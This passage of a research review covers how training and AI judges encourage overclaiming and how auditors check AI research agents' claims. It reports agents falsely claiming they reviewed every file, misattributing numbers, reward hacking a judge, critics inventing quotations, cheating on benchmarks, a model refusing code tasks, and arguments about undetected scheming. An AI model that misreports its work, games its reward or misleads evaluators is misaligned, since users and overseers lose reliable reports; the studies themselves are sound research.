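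Training can also produce more convincing arguments for wrong answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. Human evaluators then had three minutes, with the passage in front of them, to decide which answer was right. When the reward model was based on general chat preferences, training raised the share of the model's answers that evaluators approved by 9.4 percentage points but barely improved accuracy. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 46.7 to 70.2 per cent. The rise was similar, from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent, when the reward model was trained on human judgments of this task.

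Evaluators reported that the trained model selected or invented supporting evidence and made arguments with subtle causal fallacies. Both overstate what the passage supports, and a judge that had only learned to ignore confident phrasing would miss them. The models are old and the time limit was short, so the rates are a poor guide to what careful readers would accept today.

Newer judges could still teach a model to avoid hedges. *Style over Substance?* (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash review different versions of 504 research papers. Adding hedges to confidently worded versions lowered all three models' scores, and so did adding emphatic words to the hedged versions. A model trained on these reviews would probably learn to state claims plainly, without hedges or emphasis, which is how overclaims are usually written.

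Training on a judge's verdicts can also push a model toward hedging. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined a widely used preference dataset in which GPT-4V, an older model, rated answers to image-based prompts. Among pairs of similar length, the preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedging expressions as the rejected ones. Some of the preferred answers may have drawn more inferences from the image, and inferences call for words like "suggests". Still, a developer can't assume that every judge penalizes hedging, and should count the hedges in the preferred and rejected answers before training.

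In *Wrong with Confidence* (November 2026), models hedged 24.7 per cent of their wrong answers and 11.1 per cent of their right ones, so a hedge was only a weak sign that an answer was wrong. Most wrong answers had no hedge, which could be because the models had learned to avoid hedging, because they often failed to detect their errors, or both.

### Guessing is a different fault

Scoring can also teach a model to answer when it should abstain. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) points out that most benchmarks give 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of the ten influential benchmarks the paper examines, only WildBench gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. Its AI judges use a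 ten-point scale that may still place "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains invented facts.

Their example is SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score if each error costs one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |

Accuracy alone favours o4-mini, which made almost four times as many errors. Kalai and colleagues propose penalising errors and stating the penalty in the question. If a wrong answer costs $L$ points and abstaining earns 0, a model that is right with probability $p$ should answer only if $p-(1-p)L>0$, or

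$$p>\frac{L}{1+L}.$$

With a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer, the model should answer only if it is more than 75 per cent sure. The researchers also tested a simple way to reduce errors: having a model answer twice and abstain if the answers are inconsistent. This lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score on ordinary accuracy from 0.71 to 0.61, so a developer would have a reason to reject it. With a stated penalty of 1, it raised the score from 0.46 to 0.55. The researchers did not train a model on either kind of score. They argue that the scores shape models indirectly, because developers use benchmark scores to choose data and methods.

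A guess is not necessarily an overclaim. "My best guess is nine casinos" claims no more than the writer knows. A model that reads a 2019 count and writes "there are nine casinos now" has overclaimed, but it receives no error penalty if there are still nine. The scoring Kalai and colleagues propose has categories only for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. They leave wording such as "I would guess" for later work.

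### Training with a critic

If a model learns to exploit a judge's mistakes, a critic might point them out during training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026). Reward hacking means raising the reward by exploiting its errors instead of doing the task better.

In one experiment, researchers trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems, using the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the baseline, the judge read each solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The solver's reward $r$ was the share of votes that the answer was correct. In debate, the same model also played a critic, which wrote an objection to the solution before the judge voted. The critic's reward was $1-r$, so it rose as the solver's reward fell. Neither reward depended on the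 answer key, which the researchers used only to measure the results.

In the baseline, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The model adopted authoritative language and unjustified shortcuts, and the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the judge's verdicts remained reliable for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent with the critic, compared with 72.6 per cent in the baseline and 77.3 per cent when the answer key supplied the reward, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the baseline and the answer key. The two-point gain is modest. Avoiding the later decline matters more, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

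Kenton and colleagues also tried having the judge compare two solutions instead of marking one. The model learned to exploit this judge faster than in the baseline, because the judge chose between solutions partly for reasons other than correctness. This fits the retest, where confident wording helped only in comparisons.

The critic also exploited the judge. In early runs without a word limit, its objections grew much longer and it won almost every case, because the judge favoured longer objections. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this, and the team thinks critics will exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. But a short limit can prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error, and an overclaim about a long set of documents may take more than 150 words to expose.

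The critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because it received more reward whenever the judge rejected the solution. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic often invented quotations. A program could detect those, but not an exaggerated objection attached to a real quotation, so this kind of training may produce critics that overclaim.

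Kenton and colleagues doubt that the results will carry over easily to tasks without checkable answers, where a judge may find it much harder to tell a plausible argument from a sound one. The judge's instructions were to assess only the final answer, so a correct answer should earn full reward even if the reasoning does not support it. But a judge looking for overclaims in a research report needs to assess whether the reasoning supports the conclusion.

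### Rewards for calibrated confidence

Another approach is to reward a model for stating the right degree of confidence. Leng and colleagues tried two versions. In one, they retrained the reward model to prefer high confidence on the better answer in each pair and low confidence on the worse one. In the other, they left the reward model alone and adjusted its score. With $\hat r$ for the score of the answer without its confidence rating, $\Delta$ for a running average of recent scores, $s$ for the stated confidence from 0 to 1 and $w$ for a weight, the new reward is

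$$r=\hat r+w(\hat r-\Delta)(s-0.5).$$

Suppose the average score is 1 and the weight is 2. An answer that scores 2 gets a reward of 2.8 with a confidence of 0.9 and 1.2 with a confidence of 0.1. An answer that scores 0 gets −0.8 and 0.8 at the same confidence levels. High confidence therefore increases the reward only for answers that score above average.

Both versions improved calibration, the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. On school mathematics, retraining the reward model cut Llama 3 8B's calibration error by 6.44 points compared with ordinary preference training and raised accuracy by 2.73 points. But neither version requires labels showing which answers are true. Both tie confidence to what people prefer or a reward model scores highly, so if fluent overclaims score well, the model will learn to state them with high confidence.

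The reward can instead be computed from an answer key, but it needs careful design. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that some schemes reward a model for answering wrongly on purpose. Suppose the reward is $1-(c-y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the stated confidence. A model that is 60 per cent sure and says so gets 0.76 on average, but it gets 1 if it gives an answer it knows is wrong and states zero confidence. Changing the reward to $y-(c-y)^2$ removes this incentive, because an honest answer with probability $p$ of being right then gets $p^2$ on average, while a deliberate error gets at most 0.

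Even this reward measures how well a model's confidence matches the truth, not whether the evidence supports the claim. A model might have learned from other sources that Atlantic City still has nine casinos. It could then cite the 2019 passage for the current number with 95 per cent confidence and earn nearly the full reward, although the passage does not support the claim. Conversely, a model that accurately reported good evidence for a medical practice would lose reward if a later trial overturned the practice. The reward also covers only certainty, so it would not penalize a model for making a causal claim with well-calibrated confidence when its evidence shows only an association.

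The two kinds of fit are more alike when the model can't already know the answer. A developer could show the model a pilot study, ask for a conclusion, and reward it according to the result of a later, larger trial. Over many such cases, the model would gain from strong wording only where strong evidence tends to hold up. This might teach it how far to trust small trials in general, but it would still be rewarded for an individual overclaim that happened to be right.

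Rewarding fit to the evidence directly means replacing $y$ with a label for whether the evidence warrants the claim as worded, and adding a penalty for claiming less than it warrants. People would have to supply or check many of those labels, but maybe not all of them, since Egashira and colleagues found that using a correct checker at one step in ten largely prevented training from stalling. When the faulty checker rewarded behaviour that worked against the task, however, training collapsed unless the correct checker was used much more often, such as at every second step.

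## Auditing claims made by AI research agents

A checker is easiest to build well when it can look up the answer, and it often can when the claim comes from an AI research agent. The agent writes code, runs experiments and reports the results, leaving logs, result files and a transcript of its commands. If the agent reports ten trials, a program can count the trials in those records.

A checker can usually compare a claim with a quotation by reading only the quotation, but an agent's log may contain thousands of numbers, and a number supports a claim only if it comes from the experiment that the claim describes. For some claims, the checker also has to notice what is missing from the log. If an agent says it read every file but never opened some of them, no line in the log will contradict it.

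Checking a claim about an experiment often requires both reading the code and rerunning it. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the Text* that reading the code shows whether it implements the method in the paper, but not whether it produced the reported results. Rerunning the code can reproduce the results, but it won't expose a result typed into the program, which will print the same number every time. Their auditing system, ReAgent, both reads and reruns the code. Reading can reveal a component that the program never uses, or invented data in place of a named dataset, and rerunning can reveal exaggerated performance. The agent that reruns the code is allowed to correct a file path but not to change the method, because it would then be testing its own version.

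Many records are too incomplete for either check. Shen and colleagues examined 188 agent-written projects and could not reliably audit 92 of them, in 79 cases because a dataset or trained model was unavailable. They classed these projects as unverifiable rather than inconsistent, much as fact-checkers separate "not enough information" from "refuted".

### What agents said they had read

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, compared what agents said they had read with the files they had opened. The researchers gave 12 models five review tasks of 100 to 519 files each, including a security audit of a billing service and a check of 240 mathematical proofs. The instructions asked each agent to explain the scope of its review. Each model did every task 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three tasks that involved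 code.

A file counted as covered if the agent saw at least one line unique to that file. Even by this generous standard, agents covered every file in only 366 of 1,140 runs. Claude Opus 4.8 then sorted the other 774 runs into three categories, using each run's final report and a list of the files the agent had missed.

- **Overclaim:** the agent explicitly claimed a complete review.
- **Omission:** the agent did not mention the gap, but made no explicit false claim.
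- **Admission:** the agent disclosed that its review was incomplete.

Unlike overclaims in general, those in this study are always false, because the transcript contradicts them.

| Model | Runs that covered every file | Incomplete runs: overclaim | Omission | Admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 64.0% | 18.7% | 17.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59.0% | 0% | 41.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 73.6% | 1.9% | 24.5% |
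| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 56.4% | 39.7% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18% | 34.1% | 56.1% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 57.6% | 37.3% | 5.1% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 9.8% | 65.9% | 24.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 55.0% | 30.0% | 15.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 51.7% | 13.3% | 35.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40% | 58.3% | 8.3% | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 62.7% | 22.4% | 14.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 73.7% | 8.8% | 17.5% |
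| All models | 32.1% | 52.8% | 27.5% | 19.6% |

Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of 240 proofs in one run but reported reading them all in full. Grok-4.6 seldom made a false claim of this kind, but it usually didn't mention what it had left unread, so a checker that tests each sentence for truth would pass most of its reports. GPT-5.6-terra wrote in one run that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". That was true, but it implied that the agent had read them all. It had opened only 136, and an agent can compile a file without reading it. By contrast, Claude Opus 5 reported in one run that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, and it named the unread ones as the main gap in its review.

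The judge's labels were fairly stable. When Smyth and colleagues had it label each incomplete run eight times, it gave the same label every time for 91 per cent of the runs. Most of the disagreements were about whether a report was an overclaim or an omission.

The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that overclaimed missed 58.2 per cent of them, compared with 32.4 per cent for agents that covered every file. Agents missed defects mostly because they read incompletely. They reported 83.2 per cent of the defects when they had read all the relevant lines and 1.8 per cent when they had not. Agents that admitted a gap in their coverage missed more defects, 76.8 per cent, but their readers knew that the files still needed checking.

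Agents did not always check the files they read. Given a single flawed proof, some agents restated the flawed step in its correct form and approved the proof. They also claimed that every step had a justification, although the flawed one had none. An AI auditor could likewise check the text it expects instead of the text it was given.

In a separate experiment with six of the models, requiring the main agent to use helper agents cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600. The share of incomplete reviews that were misleading, through overclaims or omissions, rose from 80.7 to 93.8 per cent, and the paper concludes that delegation does not improve honesty. But the number of misleading reviews fell from 276 to 183, so a user would still be better off with the helpers.

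These rates apply to long, tedious reviews. Smaller and simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour, so the researchers made the tasks more demanding, mostly by trying them out on Claude Opus.

### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

An auditor can tell fairly directly from a transcript whether an agent opened a file, but finding the source of a number is harder. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) studied papers by nine AI agents on 15 open scientific problems. They labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions. Of the numbers, 211 were results, and the rest were settings or extraction errors. They could trace 158 of the results to the right source. Another 47 were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run, and only six were not in the files.

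Most of the unsupported numbers appeared in the files but measured something other than what the paper claimed. One paper reported a score of 0.9992 for its proposed method, but the figure came from a run of the baseline that method was meant to beat. Another reported a multiplier of 1.57, which matched only the number of seconds a step had taken. A program that only searched the files for each number accepted between 87 and 95 per cent of the unsupported ones.

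Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that uses no language model and always gives the same answer for the same files.

1. It finds every entry in the result files that rounds to the reported number.
2. It scores each entry by how many words its label and file path share with the text around the number in the paper.
3. It repeats the search with ten nearby decoys, such as 0.4573 and 0.4593 for a reported 0.4583.
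4. It certifies the number if the best score is at least 0.12 and beats the score of every decoy.

If $C$ is the set of words around the number and $E$ the set of words attached to an entry, the score is

$$s=\frac{|C\cap E|}{\sqrt{|C\cup E|}\,\sqrt{|C|}}.$$

Shared words raise the score, and long labels lower it because they would overlap with almost anything. One sentence about "half-chain entropy" gave the value 0.8749. The best match was an entry labelled as half-chain entropy with the value 0.87487. It scored 0.38, so the checker certified the number. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000, which matched 24 entries. The best match was a configuration setting that scored 0.11, so the checker did not certify the result.

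The researchers also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the labelling guide, the text around each number and the three best-matching entries. The model accepted 95 per cent of the traceable numbers, but also 19 of the 53 that were not traceable. All 19 came from the wrong source, and the model rejected all six numbers that were missing from the files. The checker accepted only seven of the 53, but also only about half of the traceable numbers.

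Their published totals for 129 numbers that played no part in tuning any of the methods show what happens when the two are combined.

| Verdict | Numbers | Traceable |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 and the checker both accept | 52 | 51 |
| Only Opus 5.5 accepts | 50 | 40 |
| Only the checker accepts | 5 | 0 |
| Neither accepts | 22 | 3 |

Opus 5.5 alone accepted 91 of the 94 traceable numbers (97 per cent) and 11 untraceable ones. The checker alone accepted 51 traceable numbers (54 per cent) and six untraceable ones. When both had to agree, they accepted the same 51 traceable numbers and just one that was untraceable. The two seem to make different mistakes, although Opus 5.5 saw only the entries that the checker's search found.

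The 50 numbers that only Opus 5.5 accepted should go to a person, because rejecting them all would be wrong four times out of five. People would have more to review than the table suggests, because the sample deliberately included many numbers that the checker had certified. The researchers estimate that the checker would certify about 23 per cent of all the results in such papers. Certification covers only where a number came from, so a correctly copied average can still appear in a sentence that claims a method works in every setting.

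Judges that assess whole papers have a different weakness, which is that they can disagree about the same papers. The benchmark's official judge, GPT-6-Astra, passed six of 30 submissions on research integrity, while Opus 5.5 passed 12 of the same 30 using the same rubric. The two judges ran in different software, which may explain part of the difference. A pass rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the judge and its set-up.

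### Finding inflated claims in a research record

How well an auditor does also depends on how the agent kept its records. DiscoveryAgent is a research system that saves each question it investigates, along with the answer and the code at that point. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) compared the system's records with those of an AI scientist called Kosmos and a general coding agent. All three had built programs to classify variable stars.

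The researchers took 50 claims from each system's final report and corrupted 25 of them to inflate the results. They altered numbers, exaggerated effects, removed limitations or described validation steps that never took place. They did this five times for each system, with a different selection of claims each time. An auditor then labelled every claim "supported", "misrepresented" or "uncertain", using the system's records.

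With DiscoveryAgent's records, GPT-5.6-Sol reached an average F1 of 0.965, about what it would score by finding 24 of the 25 corrupted claims with one false alarm. With only the report, its F1 fell to 0.268. It also scored low when given only the reports from Kosmos (0.135) and the coding agent (0.315). Part of the drop comes from the scoring, which counted "uncertain" as a miss even though it is a sensible answer without the records. Still, an auditor that sees only the finished report has little chance of catching inflated results.

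Auditors also did worse with the records from Kosmos and the coding agent, especially the weaker auditors, GPT-5.6-Terra and GPT-5.6-Luna. The records usually contained the evidence, but it was hard to find or to tell apart from other results. The table shows some of the corruptions that GPT-5.6-Sol missed.

| Record | Corruption | Audits that caught it | Where the evidence was |
|---|---|---|---|
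| Kosmos | Data coverage in one colour band raised from 44.3% to 58.7% | 3 of 6 | In another file that the summary pointed to |
| Kosmos | Confusion between two rare classes lowered from 43% to 34% | 5 of 9 | Inside a notebook's output, not in the main table |
| Coding agent | Scores for rare classes inflated | 7 of 9 | In summaries that mixed several versions of the model |
| Coding agent | Warning removed about using the same data to choose and to evaluate the model | 0 of 3 | Spread across separate experiments |

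The systems differed in their claims as well as their records, and the differences in claims could have made some corruptions easier to spot. Queen and colleagues had other models rate the difficulty of each corruption. Among corruptions of similar difficulty, auditors still found more with DiscoveryAgent's records. But every corruption was added after the research had finished, so the correct version was always somewhere in the record. An agent can also make an error during the analysis. In a genetics study, DiscoveryAgent had grouped genes into related families by the first letters of their names, which undermined one round of results. A report of those results could match the record and still claim too much. An audit found this error by questioning the method rather than by comparing the report with the record.

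The same team gave eight human reviewers an hour to examine an AI-written paper containing 36 planted errors. Four had an AI auditor with access to the research record, and they found 3.5 errors on average, missing about 90 per cent. The other four had only the paper and its code, with no AI tools, and found an average of 0.25. The groups are tiny, and the experiment doesn't show whether the AI or the fuller record explains the difference.

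### When sound studies add up to a misleading safety case

These audits depend on a record that can settle the claim. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers research where such a record may not exist. Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend. One plan is to have AI agents do more and more of it, with each generation helping to show that the next is safe. The paper argues that this could produce a convincing but badly wrong case for safety, even if no agent tries to sabotage the work. The argument has five main premises.

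1. The research has to end in an overall safety assessment. This is an estimate of the probability that the next system is not scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden goal. To justify releasing the system, the estimate must be accurate and the risk must be low.
2. Some of the judgments behind the assessment have no clear criteria, and people get them systematically wrong. Researchers can't release a dangerous system to see what it does, so they rely on substitutes such as honesty tests and have to judge what the results mean for real use. They also have to combine many studies whose errors may be related.
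3. Errors in AI research will probably be harder to spot than errors in human research. Training on human approval leaves the errors that people tend to overlook. Agents also make unfamiliar mistakes, share training data that can lead them to the same mistake, and produce more work than people can review. Some of their arguments may be too hard for people to follow.
4. Later experience cannot safely correct the errors. Physicists eventually gave up the idea that light travels through an invisible "aether", partly because experiments contradicted it. A mistaken safety assessment could lead a developer to release a dangerous system before anyone found the mistake.
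5. No known training method reliably solves the problem. Feedback from people rewards what they approve of, right or wrong. Training on easier tasks helps only if the skill carries over to harder ones, which is difficult to confirm without a way to check the harder ones. Debate and similar methods still leave difficult judgments to people, and they have no good way to combine related uncertainties.

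To illustrate the problem of related errors in the second premise, suppose ten studies each have a 20 per cent chance of missing a scheming system. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on an assumption that has a 5 per cent chance of being false, and none can detect the system without it, the chance is at least 5 per cent. Even if each study's stated uncertainty is correct, a combined conclusion that treats the errors as independent would be a serious overclaim, and checking the studies one at a time would not reveal it.

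The evidence for the third premise is mixed. An earlier experiment found that training on approval made wrong answers more persuasive to human evaluators, and agents often misreport their own work. But a program can catch an agent that falsely claims to have read every file, and Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many current errors are relatively easy to catch. They expect errors to become harder to catch as agents take on work that is harder to verify, but the studies of agents' records cannot show whether this will happen.

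*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports more encouraging results on work with measurable targets. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For up to 48 hours, each agent repeatedly proposed a training method and tested it on several benchmarks. For all ten faults, the model trained with the best method also outperformed the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw, and the improvement carried over to larger models.

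The agents' best methods also beat the best human ideas on all seven faults for which experienced researchers had submitted ideas. This comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while each winning AI method was the best of roughly 150.

These results address the second premise because each method's success was measured on benchmarks chosen in advance, so at least some alignment research does not depend on hard-to-check human judgment. They also bear on the third premise, since testing on the unseen benchmark can reveal that a method only appears to work. A monitor found cheating in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a higher score by chance, and none of the reported methods involved cheating. However, methods that agents developed against only one benchmark did not generalise well,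 so a good score can still overstate what a method achieves.

The experiments do not address the rest of the argument. They can support the claim that a method reduced deception on certain tests, but "this model will not deceive its users" is a much stronger claim, and someone still has to judge how far the tests support it. The researchers accept this. They chose measurable faults partly because of the argument by Bowkis and colleagues, and they say their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. The two papers are therefore compatible, but how much of a safety assessment can rest on measurable targets remains an open question.

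The remainder could be studied with an exercise that Bowkis and colleagues propose. One team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team tries to find them with AI help. This would extend the DiscoveryAgent test from a single report to a body of research. Some collections should contain only sound papers and an overconfident conclusion about them as a whole, because a reviewer who checks each paper separately would miss that problem.
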